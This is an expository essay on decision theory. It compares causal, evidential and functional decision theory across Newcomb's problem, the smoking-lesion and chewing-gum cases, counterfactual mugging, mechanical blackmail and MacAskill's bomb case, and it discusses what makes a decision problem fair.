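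The proposal fits the machine case fairly well. A programmer acts by writing the code, and under CDT the value of that act depends on its effects, including what later predictors will find. So a programmer who follows CDT and expects her machine to meet Omega should build a one-boxer, at least for scans that come after she writes it. But the new name leaves part of the dispute unresolved, because Gloria also takes one box when the prediction came before any commitment she could have made, and Yudkowsky thinks she is right. The programmer would call that a mistake, and she would take both boxes herself if Omega had scanned her brain the day before.

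## The alphabet box and the chewing gum: which contests are fair

Gloria gets her million whenever Omega predicts her correctly, but no decision rule does best in every problem someone could invent. In 2010 Yudkowsky therefore tried to say which problems should count when people judge a rule by how well its followers do.

One contest he wanted to exclude is the Alphabetical Box, in which Omega rewards only agents who choose by alphabetical order. If the options are box A and box B, an agent who takes box A because "A" comes before "B" gets the prize, but an agent who takes the same box for any other reason gets nothing. If every contest counted, this one would be a point in favor of choosing alphabetically under the winning criterion.

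A decision rule can't be judged only by its average result over many problems, because that average depends on which problems are included and how often each one occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that "alphabetical decision theory" does poorly in most problems. But in a world full of Alphabetical Boxes it would have the best average, and few people would call it rational even there.

### A gene for chewing gum

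Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case shows that the criterion also needs care about whose results to compare. A medical study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A later study finds out why. Many chewers carry a gene that makes people prone to abscesses and also gives them a tendency to chew gum. Once the researchers separate carriers from everyone else, the death rates are:

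| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Do not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for people without it, so chewing is the better choice either way.

Chewers still die more often as a group. If 95% of chewers and only 5% of non-chewers carry the gene, about 85% of chewers will die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence the way EDT usually does will not chew the gum, because chewing would be strong evidence that she carries the gene.

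The first three steps of the riches argument also hold for chewing gum if we count deaths instead of dollars. Non-chewers do better than chewers on average, and anyone who has read the studies can predict this. If a choice that predictably goes with worse results were always irrational, chewing gum would be irrational. Yudkowsky thinks people should chew, so he, like Lewis, can't accept the disputed premise in that simple form.

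A chewer who dies of an abscess has not chosen badly. She very probably had the gene before she bought gum, and the gum reduced her danger. The difference in deaths between chewers and non-chewers mostly reflects who has the gene.

When we compare decision rules instead, the chewers do better. If half of each group carries the gene, about 485 of 1,000 CDT followers, who chew, will die, compared with about 550 of 1,000 EDT followers, who don't. The same kind of comparison favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as in Greene's imagined experiment, which varies the decision theory that people follow.

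Philosophers more often discuss a case about smoking. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer, while people without it have a 1% risk. Smoking itself is harmless. The pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, so the stakes are the same as in Newcomb's problem. In both cases, something the agent's act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then takes or leaves a sure $1,000.

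Gibbard and Harper thought that a consistent person must treat the smoking problem and Newcomb's problem alike, either smoking and taking both boxes or refraining and taking one. Yudkowsky wanted to smoke but take only one box.

He uses precommitment to argue that the cases differ. Like Rachel on Thursday, a follower of CDT would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction. But she would refuse a binding promise not to smoke, even one that took effect before any cancer spread, because the promise would do nothing for her health. This is a good argument because the causal decision theorist has to accept it by her own standard. It leaves open whether the difference still matters once the predictor has finished, the question that divided Rachel and Irene.

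Defenders of EDT also deny that their theory tells people to give up smoking. If the lesion works by producing a craving, a person can notice the craving before she decides, and smoking then gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Sjölander points out that if everybody chose strictly by EDT or CDT, and the lesion changed neither their theory nor their beliefs, it could not affect who smokes. For it to have an effect, some people would have to choose in another way. A follower of EDT who knows this may doubt that the statistics apply to her.

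Yudkowsky and Soares treat the smoking case as independent evidence that EDT is irrational. These defenses weaken that evidence, but they do not justify simply comparing people who smoke with people who don't. That comparison would be misleading even if EDT never recommended abstaining.

### Acts, decisions and procedures

Yudkowsky's restriction depends on what determines an agent's payoff. A problem is action-determined if the payoff depends on the agent only through the act she performs, and decision-determined if it depends on her only through what she chooses or would choose. Let *a* be her act and *d* her decision-type, which is the choice she is the kind of agent to make, whether or not she has made it yet. Let *s* be any circumstances that depend on neither.

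- Action-determined: payoff = f(s, a)
- Decision-determined: payoff = f(s, d)

As long as people do what they decide to do, every action-determined problem is also decision-determined.

The chewing-gum case is action-determined. The gene belongs to *s*, and for a given gene, the risk depends only on whether the person chews. The gene helps produce the decision, but nobody assigns the gene by examining the decision.

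Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, because Omega pays everyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. It is not action-determined, because the contents of the opaque box depend on what Omega expects the agent to choose. The Alphabetical Box is neither, because two agents can choose the same box and get different payoffs depending on how they reached the choice.

| Problem | Action-determined | Decision-determined |
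|---|---|---|
| Chewing gum | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, usual version | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's rule about coins | No | No |
| Alphabetical Box | No | No |

Nozick's original problem fails the test because Nozick specifies in a footnote that the being leaves the second box empty if it predicts that someone will let a coin toss decide. If the coin tells that person to take only the second box, they do what a one-boxer does but get nothing because of how they decided.

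An easy repair is to count "toss a coin" as a third option alongside taking one box and taking both. The being then responds to which of the three options she chooses, so the problem is decision-determined again. But the repair shows that the test depends on how one lists the options. Someone could also list "take the first box in alphabetical order" as an option in the Alphabetical Box. To resist this, Yudkowsky needs some account of what distinguishes a choice from a way of choosing. For coins the answer is fairly clear, since tossing one is something a person does.

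Yudkowsky claims that CDT is optimal on action-determined problems and Gloria on decision-determined ones. When payoffs have the form f(s, a), everyone who performs the same act in the same circumstances gets the same payoff. CDT picks the act with the highest expected payoff, so if the agent's beliefs about *s* are accurate, no rule working from the same information can do better on average. When payoffs have the form f(s, d), Gloria picks the decision-type with the highest expected payoff. Nobody can beat her by reasoning differently, because the payoff doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its decision.

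Sjölander proves a version of the claim about CDT. He assumes that agents have correct beliefs of the kind their theory uses, and that an agent's decision theory affects her utility only through the act it leads to. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, including EDT.

A theory that gives different people different advice can do better than one that gives everyone the same advice. Suppose that 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off not smoking. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, is based on the average effect and so recommends smoking to everyone, which gives only 70% the better result. His own "personal decision theory", in which each agent considers the effect on herself, gives everyone the better result. This is less damaging to CDT than it sounds, because a person who knows that she hates cigarettes can include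 that in an ordinary causal calculation. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood CDT this way.

Both of Yudkowsky's optimality claims follow almost directly from his definitions, since each rule maximizes over whatever can affect payoffs in its class of problems. Gloria's advantage is that her class includes all of CDT's and more. But if a larger class is better, one could also admit problems whose payoffs depend on the agent's procedure. No rule is optimal on that class, because for any rule someone can invent a predictor who punishes agents for using it.

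So Yudkowsky needs a reason to draw the line between fair and unfair contests at decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares give one when they distinguish between having no say in one's decision procedure and having no say in one's action. They think it would be unfair to fine a person for the kind of mind she has, but that she can always take one box. A causal decision theorist agrees that she can, but adds that by the time the person does so, she has no say in what Omega predicted.

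### Fair problems

By 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares were defending functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, and like Gloria she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares called a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand.

The condition about beliefs rules out surprises, such as the secret payments to two-boxers that Lewis considered. The words "in the dilemma at hand" rule out rewards for what a person would do somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She would give FDT agents nothing, whatever they did when they met her. They don't think this shows which theory is better for making decisions, just as FDT gets no credit when someone punishes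 people for using CDT.

They grant that no theory does best in all settings. They say that FDT seems to match or beat CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one where it loses. They present this as promising, provided someone can find a satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

A footnote explains why that is difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona and their CDT agent Carl. Suppose I have a copy of Fiona and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. If there are two buttons and the copy presses the left one, Carl can press the right one and escape. Fiona can't, because the copy chooses whichever button she does.

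The game doesn't punish anyone merely for using FDT. Once the copy has pressed a button, anyone who presses the other one goes free. A causal decision theorist can therefore count it as a fair, action-determined problem in which FDT loses. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's in a matching game that punishes acting like a copy of *Carl*. They admit they don't know whether a matching game always exists, or how to construct one in a principled and general way.

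Fiona's excuse is much like Rachel's. Just as Rachel could never have gotten the million, Fiona never had a safe button, because the copy would always press the one she pressed. The proposed remedy is to adjust the contest until the agents start from comparable positions. Causal decision theorists ask for the same thing when they insist on comparing people whose boxes have the same contents. FDT's defenders need a reason to allow the adjustment in the copy game and refuse it in Newcomb's problem.

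In the copy game, Fiona is punished whatever she chooses, whereas in Newcomb's problem a person who chooses one box will usually be rich. But Lewis accepted this claim about one-boxers, which is an indicative conditional, and thought it irrelevant.

Schwarz found another problem of this kind while refereeing the 2017 paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines someone deciding whether to have children. She is sure children would make her life miserable, though she would rather have a miserable life than none. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, she would probably not exist, so FDT tells her to have them. An FDT agent in this position has a much worse life than a CDT agent.

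A defender of FDT can object that the case is rigged against it, since the father follows the same theory whatever theory his daughter follows. If his theory had to match hers, fathers who followed CDT would decline to have children, and daughters who followed CDT would rarely exist to enjoy the benefit. This remedy, the same one as in the footnote, is easy to apply here, but it changes the problem. The daughter in Schwarz's case has evidence about the father she actually had, and telling her that she would do well with a different father does not answer her question.

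Daniel Hintze had tried a more formal approach in his 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. He defined one decision procedure as dominating another if it does well wherever the other does well and also on problems where the other does badly. This avoids averaging, so nobody has to say how common each problem is, but someone still has to decide which problems to include. Including a single Alphabetical Box would stop every other procedure from dominating the alphabetical one.

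### Fair by whose standard?

Schwarz's main complaint about fairness is that "depends only on the agent's behavior" can mean several things. If it refers to evidence, Schwarz says, EDT will often outperform FDT, and EDT's defenders will say this is the right standard. If it refers to what the agent's choice can affect, causal decision theorists will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. He can vaguely see a third reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he calls it "very special and peculiar" and tailored to FDT.

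The complaint seems right, because under each reading the theory built around that kind of dependence has an advantage in the contests that count as fair. Bales made a similar point about the phrase "make a difference", and appealing to fair problems does not avoid it. A causal decision theorist who counts only action-determined problems as fair can say that CDT never loses a fair contest, and can defend this with the same sort of argument Yudkowsky gave for Gloria.

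In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that one can draw the line between a lesion and a predictor. He imagines a physical process, S, that tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in the box. If S does both directly, it is like the lesion, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. If S instead puts the money there through another agent, who looks at S and fills the box if S is going to make the person take one box, FDT's defenders will presumably recommend one-boxing. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that one extra agent in the chain should matter so much. There are also cases in between, such as an agent who hardly understands what it is doing.

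Yudkowsky's definitions suggest a partial answer. If a person who has S but would take both boxes anyway finds the money, the payoff depends on S, as the risk of abscesses depends on the gene, and it makes no difference whether another agent was involved. If she finds the box empty, the payoff depends on her decision. This test groups some of MacAskill's predictors with the lesion, which removes part of the arbitrariness. It does not help with a predictor who relies partly on S and partly on other signs of what she will do.

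MacAskill's other examples show the same difficulty more clearly. In one, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so on the most natural interpretation FDT says to take both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to him that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

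That answer has more force against someone who came to one-boxing through EDT's calculation than against the winning criterion. A Scot who adopts a two-boxing rule is still a Scot, so she will find the same amount in the box and leave with $1,000 more.

Sjölander's 2026 framework gives these cases a common measure, although he does not describe it as a theory of fairness. He takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a decision theory, through education for example, and asks which theory would produce the highest average utility. In Newcomb's problem, let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if the population followed CDT instead of EDT. EDT's followers give up the $1,000, and CDT's followers lose the million more often. CDT comes out ahead if

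Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000

that is, if Δ is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor who looks only at nationality, age or sex has a Δ of zero, so CDT wins by $1,000. A predictor who is 99% accurate whichever theory people follow has a Δ of 98 percentage points, and EDT wins by $979,000.

Between these extremes Δ can take any value, so the policy-maker doesn't need to decide whether a process is a "real" predictor. The verdict still flips at one point, as EDT's advice does at an accuracy of 50.05%. Near that point, following either theory earns almost the same amount, so it matters little which side a case falls on.

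Sjölander also states two formal assumptions that are close to Yudkowsky's two classes. The first, which he uses for his result about CDT, is that a theory affects utility only through the act. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption whenever the predictor can detect the effects of a person's theory. The second is that any two theories that recommend the same boxes to everyone lead to the same predictions. This excludes a predictor who treats some one-boxers worse than others because of their reasoning. If the beliefs used in EDT and CDT are correct, every rule that always recommends one box does as well as EDT, and every rule that always recommends two does as well as CDT.

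### What a performance figure measures

A causal decision theorist can accept all of Sjölander's arithmetic and still take both boxes. She will say that he has worked out which theory a policy-maker should promote, and that she is not a policy-maker.

MacAskill describes this gap with distinctions from moral philosophy. We can evaluate agents, characters, rules or decision procedures as well as acts, and the best of one kind need not go with the best of another. The philosopher Brad Hooker's version of rule-consequentialism, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences but judges acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act may not be the one with the best consequences.

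He also separates the standard of success from the method for achieving it. In chess, a player wins by delivering checkmate, but players do better if they follow rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, learning that utilitarianism is true might make someone behave worse by utilitarian standards, for instance if people stopped trusting her.

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between several readings of "utility achieved". Their claim that functional decision theorists achieve more utility compares agents, and it is unclear whether they also mean to compare acts. CDT can be a standard for judging acts even if people who try to follow it end up poorer. He agrees with something like the spirit of the criterion but thinks FDT does very badly by it on any precise reading, mainly because of a case where it recommends taking a box with a live bomb in it.

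Schwarz accepts that one can compare agents over their whole lives. This amounts to asking which rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its utility. But the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If somebody were going to give FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents great ones, the engineer should not build an FDT agent. A commenter replied in 2019 that no decision theory can protect its followers from people who punish them for having it, so this is hardly a point against FDT. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank theories in the abstract. But an engineer has to build for the surroundings her agent will meet, even if they are unfair.

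The same commenter argued that CDT does better than FDT only in situations that are impossible if predictors are perfect and rare if they are merely reliable. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He proposed a different test, which compares the theories' results across many kinds of problem and ignores how each problem arose. Selfish CDT agents generally win on this test, since they take the extra $1,000 whatever the boxes hold. He added that he could not prove his test was more adequate.

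Noah Topper would rather avoid such disputes. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), he argues that all three theories are attempts to maximize expected utility, so people should adopt whichever does it most effectively. He has them compete in a simulated evolutionary environment. A simulation can usefully show which rule spreads under given conditions, but the programmer must first choose the games, the payoffs and how the players meet, and the two sides disagree about those choices.

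Performance also depends on what the agents want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. Selfish CDT agents confess even when the other prisoner is an exact copy. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own will stay silent. If he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes from Omega, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

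## Open boxes, blackmail and a bomb

Followers of EDT get rich in Newcomb's problem because they choose before they know what the opaque box holds. In a passage Greene quotes, Gibbard and Harper describe a variant in which the chooser first takes the contents of that box and learns what they are, then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Later writers usually get the same effect by making both boxes transparent.

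EDT and CDT agree when both boxes are open. If the chooser can see the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 under both theories and leaving the $1,000 behind is worth $1,000,000, because her choice gives her no new evidence about contents she can already see. If the million is missing, she can have $1,000 or nothing. Followers of both theories therefore take both boxes, and a good predictor foresees this and leaves out the million.

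Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the predictor fills the box only if she expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she is right 99% of the time, and everyone who finds an empty box takes the $1,000, the average winnings are:

- People who would leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- People who would take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

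The riches argument now counts against EDT too. EDT's followers end up as poor as CDT's, and just as predictably, so people who would leave the $1,000 can ask both groups why they aren't rich. Greene concludes that the riches EDT's followers gain in the original problem do not vindicate their theory, because its success does not carry over to this one.

### Once the chooser has looked

Lewis had proved that no predictor can convincingly announce a reward for whatever EDT rejects. With open boxes, the predictor does reward people for leaving the $1,000, which EDT rejects. This is consistent with Lewis's proof, which concerns what the chooser expects at the moment of choice. The proof compares the probability of the million given that she takes one box with its probability given that she takes both. While the box is closed, the announcement raises the first probability and lowers the second.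 Once she has looked, both are 1 if she saw the money and 0 if she didn't. Leaving the $1,000 is then no longer evidence that she will get the million, so EDT rejects it even though the predictor rewards it.

Lewis's result stands, but defenders of EDT now need the same excuse he used. Most agents who follow EDT could already see that the box was empty when they chose, so they could not have won the million.

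A follower of EDT could also refuse to look, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. If wearing it restores the original problem, she expects $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it, so she should pay up to $979,000 to avoid learning what the box holds. They find this alarming because they think a rational person should be able to ignore information that doesn't help her. A follower of CDT has no use for the blindfold once the predictor has gone, because she would take both boxes even with it on.

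In another of their examples, information costs only EDT's followers money. A homeowner hears a rumor that she has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in either of two cases: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not pay. Followers of EDT pay when they get the letter, because paying means that the house is sound. Followers of CDT refuse, since the money does nothing about termites. Termites are equally common in both groups, but EDT's followers also lose $1,000 whenever their houses are sound. Before the letter came, EDT too would have favored a plan to refuse.

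An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million. She compares what would happen if her decision procedure gave one answer or the other, including what she would probably see in the boxes. If her procedure recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius calls people who accept this conclusion "insane". Greene thinks this reaction comes from asking only which act has the best effects. His own experiment compares decision theories instead, and the theories that recommend leaving the $1,000 make people rich whether the boxes are open or closed.

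Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the choice before or after the chooser looks. Before she looks, she does best with a plan to leave the $1,000, but once she has looked, she does best to take it. Writers on these problems use the word "policy" for such a plan, which assigns an act to each thing a person might observe.

### A ride out of the desert

People who would take both open boxes often hesitate over Parfit's stranded traveler. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveler is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. The driver cannot make her pay, but detects lies with 99% accuracy and will leave her behind if she judges the promise false. Dying would be as bad for the traveler as losing $1,000,000.

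Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep the money once she is in the city, so a follower of either cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her behind. Someone who would pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and her life in the other, an average loss of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for someone who would not pay. The difference, $979,010, is the same as that between the two groups in the open-box problem.

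Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat the two problems as equivalent. In each, one person provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the other to give up $1,000 after receiving it. They suggest that people judge the problems differently because Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money left behind in a box and the desert case to the danger of dying, or because a traveler who keeps the money betrays her rescuer. They conclude that intuitions deserve little trust when they depend so much on how a problem is described.

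If gratitude and a promise explain why paying the driver seems right, the case doesn't support leaving $1,000 in a box that nobody owns. One could remove the promise by supposing that the driver says nothing about money until they arrive. She then explains that she rescued the traveler because she predicted that the traveler would leave $1,000 on the back seat. The arithmetic is the same, but it is much less obvious that the traveler should leave the money.

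### A coin that has already landed

The traveler who pays has already had her ride, but in "counterfactual mugging", a problem Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, the person asked to pay has received nothing. Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You know that Omega is honest and predicts well, and that nothing else will ever depend on what you do now.

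Assume for simplicity that Omega never errs. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing at all. CDT and EDT both say to refuse, although a follower of either would gladly have bound herself to pay if she had heard of the game before Omega made its prediction.

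Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI, describes a similar case that seems closer to everyday life. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and lose $1 if you don't, but nobody enforces payment. If you win, the predictor pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. People who would honor the debt gain 50 cents per bet on average, and people who would walk away never collect anything. Vaniver sees the lost dollar as the price of winning $2 the other half of the time.

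Put this way, handing Omega $100 looks like ordinary honesty about a debt. But people who settle real bets usually also pay because they agreed to the terms and because others will refuse to bet with them if they don't. In Nesov's version, you agreed to nothing, and Vaniver stipulates that the bet has no effect on the rest of your life. The only remaining reason to pay is that paying belongs to a policy that was worth having before the toss, and a follower of CDT or EDT does not count that as a reason.

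### The price of refusing a blackmailer

In the mechanical blackmail problem, the better policy can cost a person far more than $100. Yudkowsky and Soares take the problem from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has a secret that would do $1,000,000 of damage each to her and her victim if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it. Once she starts the program, she cannot stop it herself, and it will stop only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Since she would suffer too, she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then gets a letter saying that the program is running.

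A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she goes ahead. An agent who follows FDT would refuse to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never blackmails that agent.

Suppose that the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, and let e be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusers then lose 1,000,000 × e on average. People who pay always get the letter and always lose $1,000. Refusing is the better policy when

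1,000,000 × e < 1,000

which holds whenever e is below 0.1%. In the paper's example, the blackmailer errs 0.09% of the time. Refusers lose $900 on average, $100 less than people who pay, so FDT says to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their agent would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%". This appears to be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110 on average.

The losses fall unevenly, which the averages don't show. If a blackmailer has an error rate of 0.09%, about 900 of every million refusers get the letter, and each loses a million dollars that she could have saved by paying a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They say that their agent refuses even after she gets the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, because being the kind of agent who refuses is advantageous.

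Schwarz calls such recommendations insane. In his example, the blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. FDT recommends not paying, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who *is* being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

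FDT's advice also depends on the size of the demand. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. The blackmailer must be more reliable for refusal to be the better policy when the demand is smaller. But for any demand, FDT recommends accepting ruin if the blackmailer is reliable enough, and Schwarz's objection applies in those cases.

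Schwarz makes the same complaint about open boxes, where taking everything gets a person $1,000 more whether or not she sees the million. FDT's followers do better only if one also counts how often each kind of person gets into each situation. Schwarz agrees that this comparison makes sense too, and admits he cannot prove from neutral premises that refusing the blackmailer would be wrong.

He also suggests that a person can resist blackmail without giving up CDT. If she is so proud that she would rather see both herself and the blackmailer ruined than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who can tell will leave her alone. This works, but it requires her to have different desires. It doesn't help someone who simply wants to keep her money and her secret, and Yudkowsky had refused in 2008 to revise his values to suit a method of choosing.

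### MacAskill's bomb

Refusing a blackmailer might do some good by discouraging other blackmailers. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill rules out such effects with a case in which you are the last person in the universe. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death.

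A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing in Left if she predicted you would take Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She also left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

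Under CDT and EDT, you should take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT you should take Left, because if your decision procedure led you to take Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, the box would be empty, and you would save $100. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. A policy of taking Left then costs D divided by a trillion trillion on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is better unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If D were a trillion dollars, taking Left would cost a trillionth of a dollar on average.

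MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes should constrain any plausible decision theory. It says that a person who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would get her, should choose the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need expected utility, which is a method for handling uncertainty, because she has none. Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of a matter of fact. MacAskill answers that a similar principle for people who are nearly certain would work just as well.

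The principle also rules out choices in cases other than the bomb. Several commenters noticed that a traveler who pays the driver violates it, because she knows that she is safe and that paying will cost her $1,000. One asked whether a person who always obeyed the principle could make a credible promise. Another said that it would forbid a country to strike back after a nuclear attack, and so would undermine deterrence. Nobody can consistently use the principle against FDT and also hold that paying the driver is rational, though these examples do not refute the principle itself. MacAskill is consistent, because he thinks the traveler should keep the money.

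Another commenter thought that the horror of the bomb misleads people. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they accept greater risks for less every day. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, optionally, raising the predictor's error rate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average instead of $100. This is a better test, but MacAskill's objection still applies, because a person who sees the fine in the left box and takes Left anyway is giving up $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

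MacAskill's description also leaves open what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, her choice shows only what you would do when Left looks safe. A defender of FDT can then avoid the embarrassing advice by saying that you should take Left when you see no bomb and Right when you see one. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are that person or the real one. Choosing Left might then harm nobody, and it might lead the predictor to leave the bomb out. But as the commenter who raised this point observed, that benefit doesn't matter to someone who cares only about herself. If she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she picks, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right.

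### Is the victim just unlucky?

Demski defends taking Left by appealing to updateless decision theory (UDT) rather than to doubts about who is real. UDT, a close relative of FDT, selects a whole policy by its expected value before any observation, and the policy of taking Left almost never leads to the bomb. He compares someone who objects to the policy because of the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favor, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver similarly argues that it would be silly to call passengers on a plane that crashes fools for boarding, because nearly all flights land safely.

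These comparisons support having the policy, but they give less support for carrying it out. The gambler has already lost and the passengers cannot get off, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost but can leave without paying, as in Vaniver's coin bet, and whether that gambler should pay is disputed. Vaniver concedes that defenders of the step from considering what an act causes to considering everything connected with it need a more compelling justification than they have given.

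Demski also argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents on the whole process. MacAskill's story includes such a process, with a predictor, a simulation and an error rate. If the story had specified only that one box holds a bomb and the other costs $100, FDT would recommend paying, as CDT and EDT do. CDT and EDT treat the two stories as the same decision, because their recommendations don't depend on how the bomb got there.

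MacAskill doubts that judging choices from an earlier standpoint makes sense at all. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier expectations, he argues, you should order avocado, which is absurd. Demski convincingly answers that the earlier standpoint ranks policies, and "order whichever I turn out to like" ranks above "order avocado whatever I learn". In most of life, the best policy is to respond to evidence in the ordinary way. It differs only where what a person observes depends on how she would respond to a particular observation, or where someone rewards her for what she would have done in other circumstances.

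### What each side must accept

For each problem, the table compares the average gain from the recommended policy, judged beforehand, with what a person loses by following it in the situation described.

| Situation | Policy | Average gain beforehand | Cost of carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open boxes are full | Leave the $1,000 | $979,010 | $1,000 |
| The traveler has reached the city | Pay the driver | $979,010 | $1,000 |
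| Omega's coin has landed tails | Pay Omega | $4,950 | $100 |
| The blackmail letter has arrived (0.09% error) | Refuse | $100 | $999,000 |
| The bomb is in view | Take Left | Almost $100 | Death by burning, less $100 |

The winning criterion is to judge a theory by how well its followers do, but "its followers" might mean all those the predictor examined or only those now facing the bomb. People who would take Left do better in the first group, and people who take Right do better in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot dismiss the bomb as an unfair problem either, because the predictor responded only to which box she expected you to take.

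David Gauthier's later rule, which permits people to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it, separates the first two rows of the table from the other three. The traveler should pay and the person with two full boxes should leave the $1,000, because each has already gained from being the sort of person who would. In the other three situations, the policy has brought the person nothing, and she may abandon it. The rule fits many people's intuitions better than either CDT or FDT. But a blackmailer who can predict behavior will know that it lets her victims give in, so people who follow it lose the protection that a policy of refusing would give them.

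Anyone who judges each act by what the agent knows at the time must accept that people who predictably follow this standard get left in the desert, are easy targets for blackmail, and would often pay to be bound to ignore it. MacAskill accepts this. His view, which he calls global causal decision theory, applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters and rules. It implies that the traveler should be someone who pays drivers, but that she acts wrongly when she pays. Defenders of EDT have to say something similar, and they can no longer cite their winnings in the original Newcomb's problem as proof that EDT is right.

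Someone who judges policies beforehand must accept that a person should sometimes choose what she knows is worse for her, even when nobody else is left to benefit. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to make this easier to accept by describing it as cooperation with one's past self. That description fits the traveler, who made a promise in the desert, better than it fits the bomb case, because MacAskill's story mentions no earlier time when you knew about the boxes and settled on Left.

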